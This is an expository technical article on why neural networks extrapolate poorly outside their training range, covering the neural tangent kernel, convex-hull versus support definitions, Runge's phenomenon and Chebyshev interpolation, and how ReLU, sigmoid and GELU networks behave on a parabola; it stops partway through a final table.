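# Neural networks outside their training range: why they extrapolate poorly, and whether different basis functions help

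## What it means to predict outside the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to examples, each a pair of an input and its output, and then apply the function to new inputs. Predicting at new inputs within the range the examples cover is called interpolation, and predicting outside that range is called extrapolation. Networks often interpolate very well but usually extrapolate poorly, even when their fit inside the range is close to perfect. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem back to experiments from 1992 in which networks failed to continue even simple polynomials.

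A neural network is built from neurons, or units. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a one-variable activation function σ, giving σ(w·x + b). Common choices for σ are the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and the sigmoid 1/(1+e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A fully connected network of this kind is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The activation function has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers computes only a linear function.

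A network with a single hidden layer is a weighted sum of neurons. Similarly, a polynomial is a weighted sum of powers of x, a Fourier series is a weighted sum of sines and cosines, and a spline can be written as a weighted sum of short polynomial bumps. The simple functions that a model adds up or composes are called its basis functions. Unlike the older methods, networks also move and stretch their basis functions during training.

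Training means reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. When fitting curves, the loss is usually the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and answer over the examples. The standard method, gradient descent, changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Support and extrapolation error

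The training support is the region of inputs from which training examples can come. If a programmer draws inputs at random between -1 and 1, the support is that whole interval, regardless of which points are drawn. Ordinary learning theory deals with new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so those new inputs also lie inside the support.

Xu and colleagues define a separate error for inputs outside the support of the training data. Let g be the true function, f the trained model, ℓ the loss, and P any probability distribution over these inputs. The extrapolation error of f is the expected loss E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))] for x drawn from P. Because P can be chosen freely, the same network can have a very small extrapolation error just outside the support and a very large one far from it, so the figure means little unless we know where the test points lie.

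Defining extrapolation by the support of the training distribution also has a drawback, because the support can't be observed directly. A normal distribution has the whole number line as its support, yet a thousand draws from it will rarely reach beyond four standard deviations. Under this definition, a prediction at ten standard deviations is interpolation, which is absurd in practice. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes this point and also relates extrapolation to the range of the actual sample, since estimation is hard wherever data are sparse, whether inside the support or not.

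### Why universal approximation does not help

The universal approximation theorem states that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region, as long as the activation function is not a polynomial. This guarantee covers only the chosen region, although people often cite the theorem as the reason why networks can learn anything.

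The universal approximation theorem guarantees a network that fits the target function on a bounded region chosen in advance, but it places no limit on the error outside that region. Van Nuland (2023) points out in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* that, under the usual versions of the theorem, this error can grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input. A network that fits a larger region also exists, but finding it by training requires data from that larger region. Petersen and Zech show that polynomials are universal approximators too, and every non-constant polynomial becomes arbitrarily large in magnitude far from the data. Universality therefore doesn't show whether a model will behave sensibly outside the data.

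Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that requiring a good approximation over the whole space is usually too strong a demand unless the target function meets some condition on its growth or decay. Van Nuland works out such conditions. If the activation function approaches a straight line at both ends, as the ReLU and the sigmoid do, networks can approximate every continuous function that approaches zero at infinity, with one error tolerance for all inputs. They cannot do this for sin(x) or eˣ without a specially tailored activation function. Runge's function, 1/(1+25x²), a standard test case for bad fits, does approach zero at infinity. A network that stays close to it on the entire line therefore exists, but there is no particular reason why training on the interval from -1 to 1 would find it.

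A very small experiment in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) shows that last gap, between what exists and what training finds. They trained 100 small ReLU networks that differed only in their random seed. The data contained just two distinct examples: input 0 with label 0, and input 1 with label 1. All the networks got both right, but they disagreed at inputs between 0 and 1 because the training loss contains no term for those inputs. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs, so that some fell between 0 and 1, made the networks much more consistent there.

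### Three curves through the same points

Suppose the data are the five points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). Here are three curves that pass through all of them:

- the straight line y = x
- a curve that follows the line up to x = 4 and stays at 4 from then on
- the polynomial y = x + 0.01·x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)

Between x = 0 and x = 4, the line, the flattened curve and the polynomial are hard to tell apart on a graph, since the polynomial stays within 0.04 of the line. At x = 6, the line is at 6, the flattened curve is at 4, and the polynomial is at 13.2. At x = 10, the values are 10, 4 and about 312.

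A model's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can represent. A ReLU network can represent both the line and the flattened curve exactly, so its hypothesis class does not determine which one it will produce. That depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning anything that favours one function over others that fit the data equally well, such as the activation function, the starting weights or the training method. Xu and colleagues stress the training method, because a network with enough units could in principle do almost anything outside the data, but gradient descent reaches only some of the functions that fit. A function's tail behaviour is what it does far from the data (grow, stay flat, decay or repeat). Five points on a line contain no information about tails, so the tails come from the model and match the truth only if somebody chose the model well or got lucky.

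The same three curves help with a phrase that turns up in claims for new architectures, "boundary stability". It has no standard definition, and talk of it tends to run together three properties:

- **No oscillation near the edge:** inside the data, the fit does not swing about as it nears the last points.
- **Bounded output outside:** beyond the data, the prediction stays within fixed limits.
- **Correct output outside:** beyond the data, the prediction matches the true function.

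A prediction outside the training data can be free of oscillation, bounded, or correct, and none of these properties implies the next. The line y = x does not oscillate, but it grows without limit. A curve that levels off at y = 4 stays bounded, but if the true law is y = x, it is off by 6 at x = 10 and by 96 at x = 100. A correct prediction also need not be bounded, because if the true quantity keeps growing, the prediction must grow with it. Showing that a network's output is bounded may therefore be useful for safety, but it is not evidence that the output is correct.

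### The neural tangent kernel

Much of the theory of what networks do outside their data rests on the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves from its random starting value during training, so the output is nearly a linear function of the changes in the weights. The kernel is a number, computed for any two inputs, that measures how strongly a small training step on one input shifts the prediction at the other. It is the inner product of the two gradients of the output with respect to the weights. In the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, training the network amounts to kernel regression, in which the prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training inputs. The kernel therefore limits the shapes the prediction can take far from the data. Xu and colleagues used this to prove that two-layer ReLU networks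 continue in straight lines, and *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to deeper ones. The prediction also depends on the random starting weights. Petersen and Zech derive an extra term for this effect that vanishes at the training points but generally not elsewhere, which fits the disagreement among the hundred networks. The NTK is an idealisation, since real networks have finite width and their weights do move, so its predictions need to be checked by experiment.

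### High dimensions and the convex hull

With one input variable, it seems obvious what counts as "outside the data". It is less clear for an image classifier, which has thousands of input variables, one for each colour at each pixel. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that nearly every prediction such a model makes is extrapolation.

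One definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting at a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem by Bárány and Füredi gives the sample size at which the hull starts to contain new points, roughly 2^(d/2)/d when d is large. At d = 100, that is about 11 trillion examples.

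The share of test images inside the hull also fell towards zero when Balestriero and colleagues used more pixels from real images, in sets of handwritten digits, small photographs and the large ImageNet collection. They then tested the features that a standard trained network computes, which describe each image with 512 numbers. With 10 of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They concluded that the models in everyday use extrapolate and still perform very well, so lying inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to performance.

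Extrapolation here means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data, whereas Xu and colleagues use it to mean predicting outside the support of the training distribution. Wu and colleagues note that the two definitions are not completely compatible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes a distribution with almost all of its probability spread evenly around the rim of a circle. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so practically every new point falls outside the hull while still being in the support, even in just two dimensions. The reverse happens in the experiment with the hundred networks, where the input 0.5 lies between the training inputs but outside the support, because no training example could have landed there. Test images normally come from the same source as the training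 images, so they lie in the support almost by construction, whether or not they lie in the hull. Good scores on them therefore don't show that networks cope well where they have no data.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) gave the most detailed reply in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. If two units each respond most strongly at their own spot along a line, their pair of responses traces a curve as the input moves from one training point to another. Between its ends, the curve stays off the straight segment that joins them, so the intermediate inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training points in the space of responses, even though they lie between those points on the line. To undo this effect, Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to compress the 128 responses in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. Eight numbers, sometimes four,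 were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space.

This part of the reply is weaker than it looks. With tens of thousands of training points in four or eight dimensions, the hull will contain most new points almost regardless of what the network has learned. Balestriero and colleagues had already found 90% of new points inside the hull using ten randomly picked features. The other finding is stronger evidence. In a 16-dimensional version, where about half the test images fell inside the hull, Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example, not hull membership, was fairly consistently associated with correct classification. Images close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly even outside the hull, and images far from all training images were at risk of misclassification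 even inside it. The tests covered only small networks and two simple image sets.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) makes a case for taking the hull seriously. It argues that test images lie a significant distance outside the hull, since they have to change significantly to reach it, and the changes affect the objects in the picture. That may well be true, but a point in the hull is a weighted average of training images, like many photographs laid over one another. A test image can be far from every such blend and still resemble an actual training photograph.

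The hull still has a practical advantage, because checking whether an input lies inside it requires only the sample. Engineers who optimise a design with a learned model use the hull to limit the search to inputs where they trust the model. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull for this purpose, because the 2021 argument suggests that the plain one may be too cautious. Researchers who model materials atom by atom use the hull to flag unfamiliar inputs and have the same problem. According to *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), this test flags most of the space in high dimensions.

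Unlike the hull, the support cannot be computed from a sample, but it separates regions where more data of the same kind would eventually help from regions where they never would. Any continuous feature map, a transformation applied to the input before it reaches the model, keeps points of the support inside the new support, whereas a curved map can move points into or out of the hull. A feature map can also move an input from outside the support to inside it. For example, a model that receives only the hour of the day gets no new inputs from next year's dates. Müller and colleagues make a related point about networks with a built-in symmetry, which behave predictably on shifted inputs that were not in the training data. Whether those predictions are correct depends on whether the true function has the same symmetry.

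## Runge's function and high-degree polynomials

Runge's phenomenon is the classic example of a fit that gets worse with more data. It occurs in interpolation, where a polynomial must pass exactly through every data point. According to Ernst's lecture notes *Approximationstheorie* (2018), Carl Runge published it in 1901, and Charles Méray had made similar observations in the 1880s. The phenomenon occurs inside the data range, although people often cite it when a model fails outside that range. Polynomials also fail outside the range, and removing the errors inside does not help there.

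Runge's function, f(x) = 1/(1+25x²), is a smooth, bell-shaped curve that rises to 1 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = -1 and x = 1. Any n+1 points determine one polynomial of degree n or lower, so 11 equally spaced points on the curve between x = -1 and x = 1 give a polynomial of degree 10. This polynomial follows f well in the middle, but between the last two points at each end it is off by up to 1.9, almost twice the height of the bell. With 21 points and degree 20, the largest error is about 60.

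### The poles at ±0.2i

The cause of the trouble lies in the complex plane, so it isn't visible in the graph of f. The denominator 1+25x² is zero when x² = -1/25, or x = ±0.2i, where i is the square root of -1. At these points, called poles, f becomes infinite. Polynomials have no poles, so none can match f at these points, which are quite close to the interval.

For this function we can calculate the error exactly. Let p be the interpolating polynomial, and let ℓ(x) = (x-x₀)(x-x₁)···(x-xₙ) be the product of the differences between x and the data points. The expression 1 - (1+25x²)p(x) is a polynomial too. It is 0 at every data point, because p equals f there, and it is 1 at ±0.2i, because 1+25x² is 0 there. If the points are odd in number and symmetric around zero, only one symmetric polynomial of degree n+2 fits this description. Dividing it by 1+25x² gives the error:

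f(x) - p(x) = f(x) · xℓ(x) / (0.2i · ℓ(0.2i))

The size of ℓ(x) is the product of the distances from x to all the data points. Whether the error grows with the degree therefore depends on whether the geometric mean of these distances is larger for x than for the pole. The lecture notes *Potential theory* give a formula for this mean when there are many equally spaced points. The mean is 0.736 for either end of the interval, 0.368 for the centre and 0.494 for the pole. In the long run, each extra degree multiplies the error near the ends by 0.736/0.494, or about 1.49, and shrinks the error at the centre by about a quarter. The polynomials converge to f between x = −0.73 and x = 0.73 and diverge outside that range.

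For other functions too, polynomials through equally spaced points diverge near the ends of the interval if the function has a singularity inside a lens-shaped curve. This curve passes through -1 and 1 and crosses the imaginary axis at about ±0.53i. Boyd and Ong (2009), in *Exponentially-Convergent Strategies for Defeating the Runge Phenomenon*, therefore call the region inside it the "Runge Zone". The wider bell 1/(1+3x²) has its poles at ±0.58i, just outside the zone, so equally spaced interpolation converges for it, at least in exact arithmetic.

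### The Lebesgue constant

Exact arithmetic matters because equal spacing also magnifies small errors in the data. If every data value is off by at most ε, the polynomial can be off by as much as Λₙε somewhere in the interval, where Λₙ is the Lebesgue constant. Each data point has a polynomial that equals 1 there and 0 at all the other points, and Λₙ is the largest value in the interval of the sum of these polynomials' absolute values.

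For equally spaced points, the Lebesgue constant Λₙ grows roughly like 2ⁿ⁺¹/(e·n·ln n), a formula that Trefethen and Weideman (1991), in *Two Results on Polynomial Interpolation in Equally Spaced Points*, trace to a 1940 paper by Turetskii. It gives about 33 at degree 10, 13,000 at degree 20 and 3 × 10¹⁵ at degree 60. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 digits, so by degree 60 rounding errors alone can throw the polynomial off by an amount comparable to the data, even when the function has no singularities.

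Trefethen and Weideman's other result helps explain why noise does so much damage. Polynomial interpolation of a sine wave at equally spaced points converges only if there are at least six points per wavelength. Random errors jump up and down from one point to the next, which is much too fast to meet this condition.

The Lebesgue constant Λₙ also bounds the error of an interpolating polynomial, which is at most 1+Λₙ times the error of the best polynomial of the same degree. For Runge's function, the best polynomial of degree 20 stays within 0.009 of f on the whole interval, but the one through 21 equally spaced points is off by as much as 60. Degree 20 is therefore flexible enough, but interpolating at equally spaced points produces a poor polynomial of that degree. The universal approximation theorem is limited in the same way, because it guarantees that a good approximation exists but not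 that fitting will find it.

### Chebyshev points

The standard fix is to place more of the points near the ends, as the Chebyshev points do. These are n+1 points spaced evenly along a half circle and projected straight down onto its diameter, which gives xⱼ = cos((2j+1)π/(2n+2)) for j from 0 to n.

With many Chebyshev points, the geometric mean distance to the data is 0.5 from anywhere in the interval, so the ends are now no worse than the middle. From the pole, the distance is 0.61. The error therefore shrinks throughout the interval, roughly like 1.22⁻ⁿ, where 1.22 is (1+√26)/5 rounded. The largest error is 0.11 at degree 10 and 0.015 at degree 20, and each further decimal digit requires about 12 more degrees. The Lebesgue constant is also small. Ernst gives the upper bound (2/π)·ln(n+1) + 1, which is below 3 at degree 20.

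Georg Faber proved in 1914 that no choice of interpolation points makes the polynomials converge for every continuous function, but with Chebyshev points they converge for any function with a little smoothness. Chebyshev points are only practical when someone can choose where to measure. If the data have already been collected at equally spaced points, one option is to fit a polynomial of much lower degree by least squares, without requiring it to pass through every point. Platte, Trefethen and Kuijlaars (2011), in *Impossibility of Fast Stable Approximation of Analytic Functions from Equispaced Samples*, note that with n data points, a degree of around √n can remove the instability, but the error then shrinks only like C^(-√n) for some constant C above 1.

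They also proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns all functions that have no singularities in some fixed region around the interval. If a method's error shrinks exponentially for all of these functions as the number of equally spaced points grows, the method must also magnify data errors exponentially. The theorem applies to splines, rational functions and nonlinear methods as well as polynomials, so it applies to neural networks too.

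### Beyond the interval

Chebyshev points stop the oscillation near the edge. The exact error formula above holds for every x, so we can use it to check whether they also improve the polynomial outside the interval. We take x = 1.5, where Runge's function is 0.017.

| Points | Degree | Largest error from -1 to 1 | Error at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced | 10 | 1.9 | 3,800 |
| Equally spaced | 20 | 60 | 110 million |
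| Chebyshev | 10 | 0.11 | 590 |
| Chebyshev | 20 | 0.015 | 1.2 million |

Doubling the degree of a polynomial fitted to Runge's function at Chebyshev points cuts the error inside the interval by a factor of seven but multiplies the error at x = 1.5 by about 2,000. Although the fit does not oscillate near the edge of the interval, it is unbounded and incorrect outside it.

The reason is that polynomials grow fast. The natural basis functions here are the Chebyshev polynomials Tₙ, defined by Tₙ(cos θ) = cos(nθ). The first three are 1, x and 2x²-1. Because a cosine always lies between -1 and 1, so does Tₙ(x) when x is between -1 and 1.

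To see what Tₙ does outside, write x = ½(z + 1/z). When z = cos θ + i·sin θ, this gives x = cos θ, and ½(zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ) equals cos(nθ), so

Tₙ(x) = ½(zⁿ + z⁻ⁿ).

Both sides are polynomials in x that agree on the whole interval, so they agree everywhere. For x above 1, solving x = ½(z + 1/z) gives z = x + √(x²-1), which is greater than 1. As n grows, z⁻ⁿ soon becomes negligible, so Tₙ(x) is about ½(x + √(x²-1))ⁿ.

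At x = 1.5, z = x + √(x²-1) is 2.618 and T₁₀ is about 7,560. If a fit gets the coefficient of T₁₀ wrong by one millionth, the prediction changes by at most one millionth inside the interval, but by nearly 0.01 at x = 1.5. The same error in the coefficient of T₂₀ changes the prediction there by more than 100. Writing the polynomial in another basis does not help. Platte and colleagues use a lemma that Bernstein proved in 1912, which implies that a polynomial of degree n that stays between -1 and 1 on the interval can reach at most zⁿ outside it. Chebyshev polynomials come within a factor of two of that limit.

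One might hope that perfect coefficients would solve the problem, but for Runge's function they don't. With ρ = (1+√26)/5, its Chebyshev series is

f(x) = (1/√26) · [1 - 2ρ⁻²T₂(x) + 2ρ⁻⁴T₄(x) - 2ρ⁻⁶T₆(x) + ...].

The Chebyshev coefficients of Runge's function, 1/(1 + 25x²), shrink by a factor of 1.22 per degree. To the right of the interval [-1, 1], the Chebyshev polynomials grow by a factor of about z = x + √(x² − 1) per degree. The terms shrink toward zero only if z is below 1.22, which means x is below about 1.02. At x = 1.5, the degree-10 term is about -407 and the degree-20 term is about 840,000, so adding terms makes the approximation worse.

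In the complex plane, the series converges inside an ellipse with foci at -1 and 1. The lecture notes *Chebyshev approximation* call such a curve a Bernstein ellipse and show that the rate of convergence on the interval depends on the largest such ellipse with no singularities inside it. For Runge's function, that ellipse has the poles ±0.2i at its top and bottom and crosses the real axis at ±1.02. The poles therefore determine both how fast the series converges on the interval and how far outside it extrapolation breaks down, even though f is smooth at x = 1.5. The strip between 1 and 1.02 is of little practical use, because at x = 1.01 each extra degree removes less than 6% of the error, compared with 18% inside the interval, and noise in the coefficients already grows there.

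### Neural networks on Runge's function

In *On the accuracy of interpolation based on single-layer artificial neural networks*, Auricchio, Belardo and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks suffer from Runge's phenomenon. Their networks had one hidden layer with random, fixed weights and biases. They found the output weights by solving linear equations, without gradient descent. They tried the sigmoid, softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) and the Gaussian exp(-x²) as activation functions.

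In the main version, the networks had twice as many hidden units as data points, so infinitely many sets of output weights fit the data exactly. The solver was meant to pick the set whose squared weights had the smallest sum. These are the errors for equally spaced data points between -1 and 1. Each number combines the errors at 4,000 test points, so only the trend is meaningful.

| Data points | Sigmoid network | Gaussian network | Softplus network | Polynomial |
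|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 16.9 | 36.7 |
| 20 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 29.0 | 754 |
| 40 | 0.087 | 5.6 | 0.12 | 882,000 |
| 80 | 0.00002 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 | 9.2 million |
| 160 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 70 |

From 40 points on, the networks were clearly more accurate than the polynomial. With 80 equally spaced points, their accuracy was fairly close to that of a polynomial through 80 Chebyshev points, which had an error of 0.000003. Randomly placed points gave similar results in the paper's plots. With only as many hidden units as data points, the error still fell, but more slowly. Auricchio and colleagues concluded that such networks overcome the Runge phenomenon.

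That conclusion calls for caution, because all three networks got worse between 10 and 20 points, as the polynomial did. At 20 points, the sigmoid network's error was 72, compared with 0.5 for a polynomial through Chebyshev points. The polynomial's error also can't really have fallen to 70 at 160 points, because the exact polynomial keeps getting worse as points are added, so the reported fall probably comes from the software.

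More importantly, the data contained no noise. The theorem of Platte and colleagues rules out combining exponential convergence with stability, and a test on one function with exact data is weak evidence about stability. The networks are also not alone in doing well on Runge's function, since Boyd and Ong described seven single-polynomial and related methods that reach high accuracy on it. All seven have drawbacks, such as inefficiency or sensitivity to small errors. The results suggest only that these networks avoid the blow-up for one smooth function at practical sample sizes, which is still useful. The tests stayed within the interval from -1 to 1, so they are not evidence about extrapolation.

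Polynomials allow a direct check of whether the surplus of hidden units is what helps, because one can give them far more coefficients than data points and pick the smallest coefficients that fit. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) did this in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* to study double descent, a pattern in machine learning where test error peaks when a model has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly and falls again when it has many more. Runge's phenomenon resembles that peak, since an interpolating polynomial has exactly as many coefficients as there are data points.

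They found that the outcome depends on how one measures the size of the coefficients. If the rule minimises the sum of squared Chebyshev coefficients, the error falls from the Runge peak as the degree grows, but the polynomial approaches zero almost everywhere, with ever narrower spikes at the data points. A constant usually approximates the function better. If the rule penalises high-degree Chebyshev coefficients more heavily, a proper double descent appears for 1/(1+36x²), which has a slightly sharper peak than Runge's function.

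They also proved that minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients of the plain powers of x gives good fits between the data points, but only for functions whose power series has no negative coefficients. Runge's function is not one of them, since its series starts 1 - 25x² + 625x⁴. So extra parameters help only if the inductive bias, here the rule for choosing among the exact fits, suits the function.

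Another recent comparison favours plain polynomials at large sizes. *SUPN* (2025) introduces shallow networks built from polynomials and tests them on versions of Runge's function with increasingly sharp peaks. The networks' error fell as a fixed power of their size, at about the same rate for every peak. The error of an ordinary polynomial approximation fell exponentially, though more slowly for sharper peaks. The polynomial approximation was a projection, which uses the whole function instead of equally spaced samples, so Runge's phenomenon did not arise.

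In machine learning, "Runge phenomenon" has become a loose label for almost any bad behaviour past the edge of the data. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026), for example, applies it to a spline-based network that fitted Runge's function closely from -1 to 1 and failed only outside that range. Runge found nearly the opposite, an oscillation inside the range, and numerical analysts use splines of fixed low degree to avoid it. Using the same label for both problems suggests the wrong remedy. Better-placed points or a lower degree can cure an oscillation inside the data, but a model that fits well inside and fails outside needs different tail behaviour.

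## A parabola fitted by ReLU, sigmoid and GELU networks

The parabola y = x² is a convenient test of extrapolation because a small network can fit it almost perfectly on a bounded interval, and the parabola keeps getting steeper outside that interval. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on x² for x between -3 and 3 and examined their predictions out to -6 and 6. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and they differed only in their activation function, which was ReLU, sigmoid or GELU. GELU is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and many language models use it.

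All three networks fit the parabola closely inside the interval and left it immediately outside. Their tails follow from the formula for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ·σ(wᵢx + bᵢ),

where unit i has input weight wᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weight aᵢ.

Far to the right, all of a ReLU network's units with positive input weights are active, and those with negative input weights output zero. The prediction is a straight line whose slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units. The parabola has slope 6 at x = 3, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x - 9. At x = 6 this line gives 27, while the parabola's value is 36. The gap between the parabola and the line is (x - 3)², which is tiny just past x = 3 but reaches 289 at x = 20.

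**Sigmoid.** Each sigmoid unit tends to 0 or 1, so the network levels off at c plus the sum of aᵢ over the units that tend to 1. In the trained network the two tails levelled off near 20 and 23, although the parabola is only at 9 where the data stop. The fitted curve still has to rise steeply at x = 3, so some units finish rising outside the data, where no training example limits how far they go. The error grows without limit because the output levels off while the parabola keeps rising, although Rocha and colleagues describe the error as bounded. At x = 200 it is almost 39,980, slightly more than the error of about 38,800 for the line 6x - 9.

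**GELU.** A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to do the same. In fact it grows on both sides. Two units with input weights 1 and -1 show why:

GELU(x) + GELU(-x) = x·Φ(x) - x·Φ(-x) = x·(2Φ(x) - 1).

The factor in brackets tends to 1 for large positive x and -1 for large negative x, so the sum approaches |x|. In the trained network, the 34 units with positive input weights gave the right tail a slope of 5.50, and the 30 with negative input weights gave the left tail a slope of -5.93. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

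Rocha and colleagues repeated the GELU fit at widths from 4 to 128. In 14 of the 15 networks, the output grew on both sides. The exception, a poor fit, had only positive input weights, so its left tail went flat. Between -6 and 6, the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did. They say this is because two lines with opposite slopes approximate a parabola fairly well over a short range, but that is also true of the ReLU network, so it doesn't explain why the GELU network was closer.

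### A target that levels off

Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, tested whether a saturating network is the right choice when the true quantity also saturates. The example was the settlement of soil under a building, given by S(t) = 100·(1 - e^(-0.5t)) millimetres after t years. Kumar trained three networks, each with two hidden layers, on 20 observations from the first two years, and all three fit those observations to within about 2 to 3 mm.

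At year 10 the true settlement is 99.3 mm. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, and the sigmoid and tanh networks predicted about 60 mm. (Tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but it runs from -1 to 1.) The sigmoid and tanh predictions correctly levelled off, but too low, because the data ended while the soil was still settling. The ReLU prediction was too high even compared with a straight line continuing the true slope at year 2, which would have reached about 210 mm. A small error in the fit near the edge of the data can produce a large error in slope.

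Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity in either direction, however many layers the network has. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the theorem doesn't establish how far past the training data the output starts to level off.

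### The linear extrapolation theorem

For ReLU networks, Xu and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers inputs with many variables. Take a two-layer network (one hidden layer) in the NTK limit, and move away from the origin in a fixed direction v. At distance t, the average slope over a further step of length h is

[f((t+h)v) - f(tv)] / h.

As t grows, this slope approaches a constant β that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the slope and β is at most a constant divided by t, so doubling the distance halves this bound.

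The proof uses the fact that a ReLU unit bends the prediction only where its input crosses zero. In the NTK limit the weights barely move, so these crossings stay where the random starting weights put them. Adding a constant 1 to the input to represent the bias turns the point tv into (tv, 1). As t grows, the angle between (tv, 1) and (v, 0) shrinks like 1/t. The share of units that have yet to switch on or off shrinks at the same rate, so the prediction straightens.

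Xu and colleagues checked this on ordinary trained networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512. They covered more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, with 5,000 random directions for each. Along each direction, they fitted a straight line to the network's predictions from the edge of the training support out to about ten times its size. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. This test is less demanding than it sounds, since a line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96, but the parabola would still miss the 0.99 threshold.

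Any finite ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become straight, but its last bend could lie arbitrarily far beyond the data. This argument doesn't cover infinitely wide networks, which can have infinitely many pieces. The theorem gives a rate at which the function found by gradient descent straightens. The constants in that rate depend on the data, so the evidence that networks straighten almost immediately outside the training range comes from the experiments.

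*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) covers infinitely wide networks of any depth. Its activation functions are those for which multiplying the input by a positive number λ multiplies the output by λⁿ, with n above 0.5. For every such network without normalisation, there is a training set that makes the average prediction grow without limit. With L layers, the kernel grows like the distance to the power n^L. For the ReLU, n is 1, so the growth is linear at every depth. GELU behaves almost the same way for large inputs, which fits the result on the parabola.

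The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns distance from the origin, which can differ from distance from the data. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, places the training data far from the origin and evaluates the network close to it. Near the origin, the prediction of a very wide two-layer ReLU network is in general quadratic, though its curvature can vanish in some directions. This doesn't contradict the linear theorem, and it matters little when engineers shift their inputs so that the data surround the origin.

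### When a linear target is recovered

Straight tails are an advantage if the true function is linear, but the network must still learn the right slopes. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK limit does so when the training data cover every direction, meaning that their support contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. The network then converges to the linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows.

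A small training set can also be enough to determine the linear function exactly, if it consists of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives, where d is the number of input variables. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by computing the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 such sets, and found no error beyond rounding.

Ordinary linear regression through the origin needs only d independent examples, half as many as the network. The network needs both an input and its negative because different units are active on opposite sides of the origin, so the slope on one side doesn't determine the slope on the other. In experiments with ordinary networks, the error outside the training data was small when the training inputs surrounded the origin, but much larger when one input variable was held constant or when some variables took only positive values.

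This is one reason accidental patterns in data can hurt. Xu and colleagues use the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Camels on grass are then a missing direction, and the network may predict wrongly there even if the true rule is linear. For the parabola, the data from -3 to 3 cover both directions, and the problem is that the target isn't linear.

### Why more data, width or depth does not help

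More examples from the same interval improve the fit inside it. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units, each of which can add at most one bend, on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points of the parabola between -3 and 3. The networks had 10, 10, 11 and 12 noticeable bends, respectively, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends changed little, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

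More units allow more bends, which also reduces the error. A network can join points on the parabola with straight pieces of width h. On a piece from a to b, the line lies above x² by (x-a)(b-x), which is at most h²/4. Shifting the line down halves the largest error to h²/8, and no straight piece of that width can do better. Halving h therefore cuts the smallest possible error to a quarter. In 24 training runs at eight network widths, the networks had errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum for the number of pieces they used.

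Outside the interval, the gain soon runs out. The last piece runs from 3-h to 3 and has slope 6-h, so at x = 6 the prediction is 27 - 3h. This gives:

| Width of each piece | Largest error inside | Prediction at x = 6 (truth: 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 26.7 |
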